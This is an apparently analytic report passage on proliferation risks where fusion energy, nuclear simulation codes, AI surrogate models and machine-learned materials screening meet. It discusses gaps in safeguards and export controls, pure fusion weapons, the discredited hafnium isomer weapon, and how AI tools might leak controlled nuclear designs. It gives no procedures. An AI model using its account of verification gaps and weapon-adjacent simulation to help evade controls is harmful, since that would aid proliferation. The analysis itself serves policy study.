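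The work of energy companies has also begun to overlap with weapons work. Somerville's *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a plant that the energy start-up Pacific Fusion is building in Albuquerque, New Mexico. By the end of the decade, the company intends to use the plant to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. The machine will link 156 modules, each the size of a shipping container. It should help the United States maintain its old weapons and design new ones without explosive tests.

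These developments weaken the argument that inertial fusion for energy can stay separate from inertial fusion for weapons, because investors in a company like Pacific Fusion now fund both. They do not give any new country a nuclear weapon.

### Should safeguards cover fusion?

Safeguards apply to uranium, thorium and plutonium, so a fusion plant that holds none of them is not routinely inspected. The Nuclear Suppliers Group leaves fusion reactors off its trigger list, although its dual-use list covers tritium. In February 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed licensing rules for fusion machines but did not propose new export controls. According to the law firm WSGR, the commission asked the public whether it should propose some, and said it could change its approach if the IAEA and other governments saw a need. Pillsbury, another law firm, says the Commerce Department generally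 controls exports of fusion equipment. The Clean Air Task Force does not expect the final rules until 2027.

Many in the industry want fusion plants to remain outside International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Michael Hua, director of nuclear science at the fusion company Helion Energy, argued for this in a February 2026 talk announced by the University of Illinois (2026). The paper behind the talk, *Nonproliferation and Fusion*, concludes that the IAEA will leave a fusion plant outside safeguards unless its design involves nuclear material. It argues that other tools can manage the risk, because a government that wanted to misuse a plant would need uranium or thorium and a way to extract the product, and existing controls apply to both. An earlier paper, *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022), calls covert production "not a credible threat", partly because environmental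 samples would reveal uranium or thorium near the plant.

The Princeton analysis supports that claim about samples, but it assumes that someone takes them. Export controls cannot substitute for sampling, because they govern the sale of a plant, not how its owner later uses it.

The two sides also disagree about whether inspectors could enter a fusion plant. The Helion paper says the IAEA could request access under the Additional Protocol to check for undeclared material. Ball and colleagues say the protocol would not apply to such a site. The protocol's standard text supports Helion's reading, since it lets the agency ask to take environmental samples at locations that hold no declared nuclear material. But this allows occasional visits rather than continuous monitoring, and only in countries that have accepted the protocol. Because this form of misuse might take months, a visit every few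 years would do little about it.

Hammoud and Khan want governments to settle the rules before companies build plants. They say no British regulator is responsible for preventing the misuse of fusion technology, even though the UK has committed more than £2.5 billion to its 2026 fusion strategy. They are particularly concerned that a commercial plant would bring neutrons, tritium, lithium-6 and deuterium together on one site, while existing rules cover each separately, if at all. They ask for an expert group led by the UK's energy department and do not think new treaties are necessary.

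Specialists at American national laboratories are also working on the issue. Lashanlo calls it imperative to address tritium diversion. *Securing The Future* (Chauvet-Maldonado, 2026), an article published by Georgetown University, discusses fusion's security challenges from a lawyer's point of view. *Panel on Nonproliferation and Safeguards Aspects of Fusion* (Glaser, 2025) recommends involving the IAEA early and designing plants so that inspectors can check them.

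Chew and Ngo warn that controls on tritium could hold back fusion in Southeast Asia, where no country has nuclear weapons and all would depend on rules written elsewhere. The 2013 panel recognised a related danger, that refusing to share technology might push some governments into secret programmes or out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chew and Ngo also consider fusion largely proliferation resistant and say that a plant could produce fissile material only if somebody designed it for that purpose. The Princeton and MIT simulations contradict this, since both start from ordinary power plant designs.

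The full safeguards system would be a poor fit for fusion. Ball and colleagues note that the IAEA already lacks the resources to meet its goals at the few existing plants that process nuclear material in bulk, and inspecting every fusion plant to that standard would strain it enormously. A right to check regularly that a plant contains no unexplained uranium or thorium would require far fewer resources and would address the form of misuse that analysts have studied most. Tritium would need separate accounting rules.

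There is still time to agree on such rules, but perhaps less than the state of the technology suggests. The Atlantic Council's *Building a Path Toward Global Deployment of Fusion* (2025) says that commercial success could lead to rapid deployment worldwide. If governments bought fusion plants on the understanding that inspectors would not visit, they would have good reason to refuse inspections later.

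## Could new physics remove the need for fissile material?

Every known nuclear weapon needs fissile material, including thermonuclear weapons, which use a fission explosion to start the fusion. If somebody found a way to release nuclear energy explosively without it, the difficulty of obtaining fissile material would no longer keep people from building nuclear weapons.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

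The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines the worst version of such a discovery in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear scientist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard also realises that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

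Szilard could not have kept that secret for long. Few physicists would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the idea. A government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It also could not confiscate all the glass and metal. Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed even in his optimistic version, where harsh policing and constant surveillance eventually restore some order.

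Bostrom's argument depends more on how many people could build such a weapon than on any individual's motives. If a billion people could build one and only one in a million wanted to, there would be a thousand attackers. The danger therefore depends heavily on how hard the weapon is to build. Bostrom thinks civilisation might survive if a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, although terrorist groups would become much more dangerous.

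From this he develops the vulnerable world hypothesis, that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson notes this restraint in a reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, but wants the dangers of stronger governance examined as carefully as its benefits.

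Bostrom does not claim that easy nuclear weapons are possible. He says that glass, metal and a battery won't make one, and that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". His thought experiment shows what would follow if someone discovered an easy method, but provides no evidence that one exists. His practical advice includes not working on laser isotope separation, which might make fissile material easier to get but would not remove the need for it.

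### What people could have foreseen

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, adds that nuclear weapons themselves would have seemed absurd a few decades before they existed. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, but he still predicted, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nothing in ordinary experience suggests that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city. Nielsen says a person had to understand relativity, particle physics and branching processes to find it plausible.

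Nielsen also questions the comforting argument that if an easy route to catastrophe existed, it would already have occurred in nature. There are so many possible arrangements of matter that only a tiny fraction would have arisen by chance, even over billions of years, while someone who understands the physics can search deliberately.

In *Scary Things That Don't Exist*, the journalist Sharon Weinberger (2008) complains that people too often cite Rutherford's mistake to suggest that, because experts have been wrong before, anything is possible. She replies that Rutherford spoke before anyone had demonstrated fission, and that the bomb surprised the public much more than it surprised nuclear physicists.

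Leahy was an expert in chemical explosives, so his confidence was never good evidence about nuclear ones. Rutherford's case is more troubling because he was an expert in the right field and was proved wrong within six years. Experiments did not reveal the splitting of uranium until late 1938. But Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated the energy it released from what physicists already knew about the masses of atoms, and a sufficiently able reader of the published data might have suggested the experiment years earlier.

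### The hafnium claim

Physicists have tested one serious proposal for a nuclear explosive without fissile material. It used a nuclear isomer, a nucleus in an excited state that it leaves slowly, mostly by giving off gamma rays. One isomer of the metal hafnium has a half-life of 31 years. A gram of it would hold as much energy as 315 kilograms of TNT, according to *Experimental searches for rare alpha and beta decays* (2019), a review of unusual forms of radioactivity. A weapon would need to release all at once the energy that the isomer normally gives off over decades.

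In January 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues reported that they had sped up the decay with X-rays from a dental machine. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), the team saw a rise of a few percent in gamma rays at two energies. This was weak evidence, because the rise was less than three standard deviations above the background. Within weeks other physicists pointed out that the nuclei would have had to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory predicted.

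In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman recalls that, as a US government adviser on arms control, he doubted the claim about hafnium but didn't want to repeat the mistake of an American admiral who had dismissed Enrico Fermi's warning about fission in 1939. So he asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, to examine the evidence. Its panel called the result "a priori implausible" and the experiment "inconclusive, at best", and suggested a proper test at a much more powerful X-ray source.

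A team from three US national laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Argonne, ran that test at Argonne with X-rays more than 100,000 times as intense as the dental machine's. If Collins was right, the signal should have been enormous. The team found no signal, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced in *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001).

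Collins objected that aluminium in the target had blocked the low-energy X-rays that he now thought were responsible for the effect. The team repeated the experiment in 2002 with a new target that avoided this problem. It again found no effect, and Argonne National Laboratory put the limits on any effect 10,000 to 100,000 times below the published claims. Collins then said the new target contained too little of the isomer. He had meanwhile reported a stronger effect at a Japanese facility, but a theorist in Moscow calculated that Collins's proposed mechanism was far too weak to produce it. James Carroll, a member of the original group, left to run his own experiments and found no triggering either.

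A simple energy calculation was just as damaging to Collins's claim. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, used Collins's own figure for how often an X-ray triggered a nucleus to calculate that each successful trigger would have required about 16 million electronvolts of X-rays and released 2.45 million. Even if the effect was real, it would have consumed more than six times the energy it produced. An explosion would have needed a chain reaction, in which gamma rays from one nucleus triggered others. Herrmannsfeldt calculated that this was impossible because the gamma rays would lose too much energy on the way.

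Some claims about the weapon could be ruled out even more easily, because they required more energy than the isomer could store. Zimmerman remembers a Pentagon estimate that a five-pound hafnium grenade could explode with the force of two kilotons of TNT. Five pounds of the pure isomer would contain only about 0.7 kilotons' worth of energy, just over a third of that.

### Why the money kept coming

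Funding continued despite this. At the end of 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a panel to consider how to make the isomer in bulk, although nobody had confirmed that it could be triggered. Herrmannsfeldt, a member, asked for someone from the Argonne team to address the first meeting alongside Collins. The chairman refused, saying it would be "too disruptive". In August 2003 Herrmannsfeldt and four other members called for an independent review of the evidence, but they had not got one by May 2004. By then DARPA had cut its two-year budget for the work from $30 million to about $15 million.

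DARPA defended the programme as protection against "technological surprise", in which an adversary develops a technology first. A Pentagon list of critical technologies drew a comparison with fission, where less than seven years separated the first scientific paper from Hiroshima. Weinberger doesn't think it was ridiculous to look into hafnium at the start, even though the isomer would have cost about $1 billion a gram to make. She objects that DARPA paid only researchers who had worked on the original experiment and never paid an independent group to repeat it. Her objection seems right, since the fear of a surprise justified checking the claim quickly, and DARPA should have done that before planning production.

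In 2004 the House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to end the programme and refused the $4 million requested for it, citing the failure of distinguished scientists to reproduce the result, according to AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004). The Senate Armed Services Committee also cut the $4 million but thought a smaller programme of basic research would be reasonable. Zimmerman writes that the Energy Department then paid for one more test, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, against the advice of every reviewer. The results were still unpublished when he wrote his account several years later.

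Measurement and calculation, more than politics, settled the scientific question. *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi 2006) summarised the Argonne work and concluded that X-ray triggering of hafnium raised no new national security concern. A later and broader Livermore assessment, *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium* (Hartouni 2008), compared the energy needed to trigger an isomer with the energy recovered and found that the process fell far short of breaking even. It attributed this to physical properties that all nuclear isomers share rather than to solvable engineering problems.

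Physicists still study how to release isomer energy. In *Isomer depletion via nuclear excitation by inelastic electron scattering*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate how readily passing electrons might release it in hafnium and two other elements. Another claim, about an isomer of molybdenum, has fared much like Collins's. The review *Advances in laser-assisted nuclear decay and nuclear excitation* (2026) reports that theorists found the proposed mechanism far too weak, and that an independent experiment then detected no significant sign of it.

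"Red mercury" is a hoax that swindlers have offered for decades, sometimes as a shortcut to a small fusion bomb. No experiment, not even a disputed one, has supported the claim that a substance with such powers exists, and the samples that police seized turned out to be ordinary materials.

### Pure fusion weapons as an arms-control problem

A pure fusion weapon would explode without a fission stage. None is known to exist. The US Energy Department has disclosed that it once invested heavily in trying to develop one but produced no credible design, and that the United States neither has such a weapon nor is developing one. The National Ignition Facility has since ignited fusion fuel in a laboratory, but with a machine the size of a stadium.

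Existing controls centre on fissile material. A pure fusion weapon would need none, so a government could build one and still pass every inspection, and its enrichment plants, if it had any, would give no warning. Governments would have to create a new system of controls around tritium and other fusion fuels at the same time as the fusion industry hopes to use them in large amounts.

Such a weapon would still be illegal for most countries. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", wording that doesn't depend on fission. But verification has a gap, because inspectors are tasked with tracking nuclear material.

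The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, goes further by prohibiting any nuclear explosion, including a full test of a pure fusion weapon. But the treaty has not entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so. It also restricts only explosions, so a government could design a weapon on paper or on a computer without violating it.

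The treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, and the hafnium affair showed how people might exploit that. Some supporters of isomer weapons suggested that the weapons would not count as nuclear because they involved neither fission nor fusion, so governments could test them freely, even in the atmosphere. Zimmerman says State Department lawyers called this nonsense, but Physics Today reported that isomer weapons would fall outside existing non-proliferation treaties. The dispute would have mattered a great deal if the physics had worked. This argument is harder to make for pure fusion weapons, because fusion is plainly a nuclear reaction.

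### How far expert opinion can reassure

Most physicists who have considered the matter would say that a nuclear weapon without fissile material isn't feasible today, but that doesn't prove that an AI couldn't reveal one. Experts may call something infeasible because measurements rule it out, or only because nobody has found a way to do it, and the second reason is weaker than it used to be.

The clearest evidence comes from computer science. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a set of short logical conditions. Researchers built many other results on the hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes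 in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, whose core algorithm an internal model found without human input.

Nobody had proved the hypothesis. Researchers believed it largely because many clever people had looked for a much faster method and failed. If a physicist calls something impossible mainly because many people have tried and failed to do it, the refutation is a good reason to trust that judgment less.

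The Argonne team measured how the hafnium isomer responded to X-rays, and no AI can change that response by reasoning about it. An AI might find a mistake in the analysis or propose an untested mechanism, but it would have to explain why several experiments detected no effect. The energy limit is even harder to get around, because a grenade cannot release more energy than it contains.

Conservation of energy is a weaker barrier to easy nuclear weapons than one might hope, though. Nielsen calculates that the electricity needed to match a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, and ordinary hydrogen and its heavier forms contain plenty of energy. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because nuclear energy is hard to release quickly. That difficulty depends on details of particular reactions and materials, which experts can overlook.

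Bostrom recounts that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and got 15. They had assumed that one ingredient would not contribute, but it contributed more than the one they were counting on. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) reports that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The designers were the leading specialists in the field, and they understood conservation of energy well.

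Bostrom concludes that when an analysis gives a tiny probability, a hidden flaw in the analysis may be the larger risk. Suppose a calculation puts the chance that some exotic weapon is possible at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and a one in a hundred chance that the weapon is possible in that case, the overall chance is about one in 100,000, which is still small but 10,000 times the calculated figure. The claim that no answer could reveal such a weapon also covers every mechanism anyone might propose, including those nobody has analysed.

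By this standard, the case that hafnium weapons won't work is strong, but the case that pure fusion weapons won't work is weaker. Fusion releases energy, and no conservation law forbids a fusion explosion without a fission stage. Experts doubt that anyone could build a usable weapon this way, but better calculations might make them more or less doubtful.

Physics has one protection that computer science lacks, which is that a new weapon design is hard to verify without a test. The community that maintains proof-checking software can use it to confirm a proof soon after receiving it, but a government that received a design for an unprecedented weapon would have no such check. Castle Bravo's designers underestimated its yield by more than a factor of two, even though weapons of its type already existed. A careful government would therefore want to test a new type before relying on it, and other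 countries might detect the test. The design could still do harm before any test, because a government would need much less certainty to start a programme than to depend on the weapon.

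## Simulation codes and the AI models that imitate them

A government that fears detection might simulate a weapon instead of testing it, and reactor companies simulate far more designs than they build. Both kinds of simulation involve calculating where neutrons go and what they do there, so the programs that do this calculation, which engineers call codes, are dual-use. The United States restricts who may have some of these codes. Machine learning complicates those restrictions because a model can learn to imitate a code from its output alone.

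### Following neutrons

A neutron inside a reactor may bounce off a nucleus, be absorbed by one, split one and release more neutrons, or escape. Experiments have established how likely each outcome is for different nuclei and neutron energies. A Monte Carlo code uses those probabilities to follow simulated neutrons, drawing random numbers to decide how far each one travels and what happens when it hits a nucleus. The code then averages the results over millions of neutrons to estimate how much power each part of a core produces, or how much radiation passes through a wall.

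Reactor designers especially want to know the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. At k = 1 the chain reaction is steady. At k = 1.01 the number of neutrons grows about 2.7 times in a hundred generations, and at k = 0.99 it falls by nearly two-thirds, so small errors in k matter. Precision takes a lot of computing, because the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of simulated neutrons, and an engineer has to simulate a hundred times as many to cut the error to a tenth.

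The best-known code of this kind is MCNP, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Wikipedia's article *Monte Carlo N-Particle Transport Code* lists uses including radiation shielding, medical physics, detector design and criticality safety (preventing accidental chain reactions in nuclear material). A hospital physicist can use the same kind of calculation to estimate how much radiation a tumour and the surrounding tissue each receive. Weapons laboratories need such calculations because a nuclear explosion is also a chain reaction, although following neutrons is only one part of a weapons calculation.

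### Who may use MCNP

RSICC, a software centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, distributes the MCNP code under Part 810 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Under this rule, the Energy Department decides which nuclear technology and assistance Americans may provide to foreign nuclear programmes. US persons and citizens of the countries in the rule's Appendix A can request the code. Others may get restricted or cloud access, case by case. In a talk on these controls, Valentine, of RSICC, said they exist because software is "an enabling technology that can aid in proliferation activities". Part 810 also covers RELAP, which simulates a reactor's coolant during accidents, and codes derived from MCNP.

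Each licence covers one person, who may not share the code or a variant of it with anyone else. Users who want the source code must explain why they need it, according to RSICC's *MCNP6.3*. In November 2001, export officials made Los Alamos National Laboratory remove the user manual from public websites, according to a notice from the laboratory. The cloud server lets people run the code without receiving a copy. RSICC told FedScoop that it monitors the server, and that if somebody hacked the server, the programs would not work on any other computer.

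RSICC licenses a product that is widely used and not secret. It has distributed more than 23,000 copies since 2010, over a quarter of them to foreign organisations, according to a 2023 conference abstract by Valentine.

Anyone can download OpenMC, which does much the same calculation. Romano, Horelik and colleagues presented it in *OpenMC* as an open-source code for research. According to the OpenMC documentation, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began work on it in 2011, and universities and laboratories now contribute to it. It became public in December 2012 and, unlike MCNP, is not export controlled, according to Wikipedia's article *OpenMC*. Part 810 exempts publicly available technology, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules do.

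A university group used published physics to produce a working alternative to MCNP within two years, so the restrictions on MCNP cannot keep the method from a capable government. They do withhold a program that its users have checked against experiments for decades, and they create a record of who asked for it.

### How a surrogate model works

Accurate physics simulations are slow, and some jobs need thousands of them. A surrogate model is a machine-learning model trained to reproduce the output of a slower simulation. *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (Yao, Yee and Lien, 2026) presents one for NACIE, an Italian test loop in which molten lead-bismuth circulates past electric heaters that stand in for nuclear fuel. The loop helps designers of lead-cooled reactors understand how the coolant circulates when only temperature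 differences drive it.

Yao and colleagues simulated the loop with Flownex, a commercial program that takes 6 to 15 minutes per run. Four inputs were uncertain: the heater power, the resistance to flow, the heat lost to the room, and how well part of the heat exchanger conducts heat. Finding the values that best fit measurements from the loop takes thousands of trials.

They first ran Flownex 800 times, spreading the four inputs evenly over their plausible ranges. Each run recorded four temperatures and a flow rate at 2,000 moments, or 10,000 numbers in all. Because these readings rise and fall together, five numbers per run captured more than 99 percent of the variation. They used 720 of the runs to train a statistical model that predicts those five numbers from the four inputs and then rebuilds the full set of readings, and they tested it on the other 80. The error averaged below about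 2 percent of each reading's range, and about 5 percent in the hardest case.

They then used the surrogate to search for the best input values. The search took 332 hours with Flownex and about 0.1 hours with the surrogate, roughly 3,000 times less, and both gave nearly the same answer. These figures exclude the 800 Flownex runs used for training and testing, which would take 80 to 200 hours if run one after another. A surrogate is therefore worthwhile mainly when people use it repeatedly. This one is valid only for those four inputs, within the sampled ranges, on this loop and with this pattern of heating and shutdown. An engineer who changed the pipework would have to run Flownex again and train a new surrogate.

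Surrogates vary widely in speed. *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2025) describes two developed at the reactor company Framatome. A neural network trained on 315 simulated days of reactor operation calculates a day of core behaviour in about 0.004 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for a conventional solver. A second model, built from decision trees, takes about as long as the solver.

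Engineers can also replace only part of a calculation with a surrogate. In *A Surrogate Boundary Condition for Improved Accuracy and Performance of Local Modeling*, Trieloff and Peterson (2026) used an ordinary Monte Carlo calculation for one component in a fusion machine and a surrogate for its surroundings. In a simplified test, the result was within 12 percent of the full calculation at every neutron energy.

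### Outside the training cases

Severe accidents are a harder test because conditions change abruptly over several days. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, used 11,000 simulations of one accident, the loss of a cooling system at one type of South Korean reactor. They kept 1,100 for testing and had their surrogate forecast each accident over 72 hours. Most forecasts were good, but about 4 percent were worse than predicting the average of each quantity. Each step of a forecast builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate.

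The researchers then rejected any forecast that strayed too far from the training data and sent those cases back to the original code, MAAP. Only about 37 percent of cases remained. None of their forecasts was worse than the average, but about 9 percent broke at least one of the study's limits on temperature errors. The surrogate also needed a timetable of when safety systems would start and stop, and part of that timetable came from the simulation it was supposed to replace. Jeong and colleagues do not claim that the surrogate is accurate for other accidents, plants or codes.

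### What a surrogate passes on

Jeong and colleagues supply their simulation data only on request, but they have published their trained model, so anyone can get the model's forecasts without having MAAP. Somebody could also publish a surrogate trained on the output of a restricted code such as MCNP, and it isn't obvious how the rules would apply. The surrogate would contain none of MCNP's program, so it may not be a "variant" under the licence, but Part 810 might still apply because it covers other nuclear technology as well as software.

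The capability a surrogate passes on depends on which cases its makers simulated. A surrogate of one reactor accident lets its user estimate what happens between the simulated cases, but it contains no general method for solving a different problem. A government without MCNP would gain much more from downloading OpenMC than from such a surrogate. The danger would be greater if someone with a restricted code ran cases that mattered to a weapons programme and then shared a surrogate trained on them. But that person would already be helping the programme by running those cases, and could send it the results directly.

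This is less reassuring if surrogates become broader. Jeong and colleagues suggest training a single model on several kinds of accident, and a model with wider training can handle more problems. Surrogates can also make good designs easier to find. Unlike Flownex, the NACIE surrogate shows how its predictions would change with each input, so a search can move directly towards better values. That helps anyone optimising something within the training range, for good or bad purposes.

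A chatbot can already help plan a surrogate. In *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT how to build one for the Monte Carlo code Shift. The plan was detailed but still required running existing codes and comparing results with established reactor experiments.

### Why measurements matter more than software

A code can solve its equations correctly and still make wrong predictions, because the equations leave something out or the input data are inaccurate. Engineers check for this through validation, which means comparing predictions with experiments. A surrogate can't replace this check, because it is trained on the simulator's output and reproduces the simulator's mistakes.

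At NACIE, some of the simulator's predicted temperatures were too low for much of the test, but the fit improved considerably after Yao and colleagues adjusted its inputs to match the measurements. Even with more measurements, they could barely narrow the estimate of heater power, because changes in the other inputs could cancel its effect. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that every input is right, and the simulator could fail in conditions where the errors no longer cancel. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), a shared set of tests for reactor surrogates, includes data from real facilities partly because artificial data lack measurement noise and the mismatch between a model and a real machine.

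Civilian engineers can check their codes against many published reactor experiments. For weapons, the most relevant measurements come from nuclear tests, and governments keep most of those results secret. Castle Bravo's designers misjudged its yield even though they had earlier tests to learn from, and a newcomer with an excellent code would have much less data to check it against.

A weapon is still possible when data are missing, because a government may accept a design it cannot fully check. In 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing that type.

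A superintelligent question-answering AI might write a better code than MCNP and learn more from the published experiments than people have, but it could not supply the results of experiments that nobody had done. It would be more dangerous if it were trained on secret test results, so developers have to consider its training data as well as its answers.

### AI in reactor design and licensing

The US Energy Department is already bringing AI companies into nuclear engineering. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025), regulators now have at most 18 months to license a commercial reactor design, and the department has enlisted its laboratories and technology companies to develop AI tools and large simulations that could speed up licensing. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would use Microsoft software to generate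 engineering and safety reports.

In 2026 the Department of Energy announced that it and its partners had used AI to convert a safety analysis written for the department into licensing documents for the NRC. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the tool, from the company Everstar, produced a 208-page chapter in about a day, while a team would typically take four to six weeks. ExecutiveGov adds that the tool identified missing information. These times cover only drafting, and qualified engineers still have to check all 208 pages.

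Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia have a more ambitious project, Prometheus. They aim to halve reactor development times and operating costs by using AI to design, license, build and run reactors, with people still involved, according to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026).

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, argues that such projects misunderstand licensing. Licensing is meant to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and they do much of that reasoning while preparing the documents. The report also warns that fluent text can hide small errors and that people tend to trust a computer's output. Checking the text properly might take longer than writing it without AI.

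Some of their evidence is out of date, including GPT-4o's score of less than 50 percent on a test of factual questions and a 2025 study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. Models are now much more capable. But their point about understanding would hold even if the AI made no mistakes, because a company could still submit a document that nobody there had thought through. This objection applies less to the Everstar demonstration than to some other uses of AI, because the demonstration began with an existing safety analysis.

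Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about proliferation. A Microsoft proposal says that licensing tools need current data on specific projects as well as old records. Companies would therefore give sensitive designs to AI providers with little experience of classifying nuclear secrets. A model trained on those designs might reveal parts of them to people export officials would not have approved. Guerra and Khlaaf say that legislators and nuclear regulators have not addressed whether existing safeguards and export controls are adequate for this risk.

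Leaks of training data from AI models trained on nuclear documents are a serious concern for enrichment and reprocessing plants, but less of a concern for conventional reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf call the knowledge, technology and materials for power plants and weapons "analogous", but a better pump or containment building would do little to help a weapons programme. Their evidence that outsiders can extract training data comes from a study of image generators, not of a model trained on nuclear documents. The threat to safeguards is also less direct than the threat to export controls, because inspectors track material, not knowledge. A leak could still weaken safeguards if it revealed how inspectors monitor a particular plant.

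RSICC's cloud server for MCNP suggests a way to reduce the risk. A developer could keep any model trained on controlled designs on a monitored system and give access only to people legally allowed to see those designs. The developer would train public chatbots only on public documents, and so would rely less on screening conversations to keep the controlled designs from leaking.

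## Machine learning for explosives and batteries

Chemists also train models on public data, some to find better batteries and others to find better explosives. Both store energy in the forces between atoms, so the two searches share some calculations. The searches differ in how fast the product should release its energy.

### Energy content and speed of release

| Material | Energy (megajoules per kilogram) | Compared with TNT |
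|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery | 0.6–1.1 | 0.2–0.4 times |
| TNT | 2.7 | 1 |
| Petrol | 42 | 15 times |

The figures for TNT and petrol come from *Energy and Power and the physics of explosions*, a textbook chapter. The usual convention for stating the size of an explosion sets TNT at about 4.2 megajoules per kilogram. Even at that value, petrol holds ten times as much energy. Chocolate chip cookies hold eight times as much energy as TNT. These comparisons favour petrol and cookies, which burn with oxygen from the air, because they leave out the air's weight. Counting it would halve the figure for cookies, to almost four times that of TNT.

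TNT is destructive because it releases its energy so quickly. It contains everything the reaction needs, so it doesn't have to mix with air, and the part that explodes first sets off the rest. A gram releases its 2,700 joules in about a millionth of a second. That is a power of 2.7 billion watts, roughly the output of two or three large power stations, while a gram of a very powerful lithium-ion cell delivers about 10 watts.

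Unlike an explosive, a battery keeps its reactive materials apart so that it releases energy as a current, usually over minutes or hours, and can be recharged. A battery that holds more energy is therefore not a step towards a better explosive. The two fields overlap more in the study of battery failure. An overheated lithium-ion cell can start reactions that heat it further until it catches fire, so battery chemists, like explosives chemists, need to know when a material breaks down and how much heat it gives off.

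### How a model screens materials

In screening, a model predicts the properties of a very large number of candidates, a program ranks them and discards most, and researchers test the few that remain. The model is usually a surrogate for a slower quantum-chemical calculation, which researchers save for the best candidates.

*Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (2024) describes a search for solid electrolytes, which carry ions between a battery's electrodes. The search began with 32.6 million candidates. AI models predicted that 589,609 would be stable, and further filters, including slower physics calculations, reduced the list to 23. Nobody had previously reported the compositions of 18 of those.

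A more recent search, *BatteryMat* (2026), narrowed 4.49 million structures to 213 possible electrode materials. It estimated each one's voltage from the difference in energy between its charged and discharged forms. It used those voltages only to choose candidates for a more careful calculation.

Some predictions are useful in several fields, while others are useful in only one.

| Prediction | Batteries | Propellants | Explosives |
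|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heat of formation (energy taken in or given off when a compound forms from its elements) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposition temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity to impact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voltage and ionic conductivity | Yes | No | No |
| Specific impulse (thrust from a given flow of propellant) | No | Yes | No |
| Detonation velocity | No | No | Yes |

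Electrolyte designers also care about viscosity and whether a liquid will react with the electrodes, according to *Generative AI-Driven Discovery of Next-Generation Electrolytes for Alkali Metal Batteries*. An earlier search described in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Solid-State Batteries for Material Screening and Performance Evaluation* also filtered for low cost. An accurate model of viscosity, reactivity with electrodes or cost would be of little use to a weapons designer, which helps make batteries a fairly low-risk subject to answer questions about.

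The general predictions in the first three rows are harder to confine to one use. A battery chemist ranks compounds to avoid those that release heat violently, and somebody else could use the same ranking to find them. But the ranking would be little help in judging whether a compound could work as an explosive, because that also depends on the properties specific to explosives.

### Small datasets and large errors

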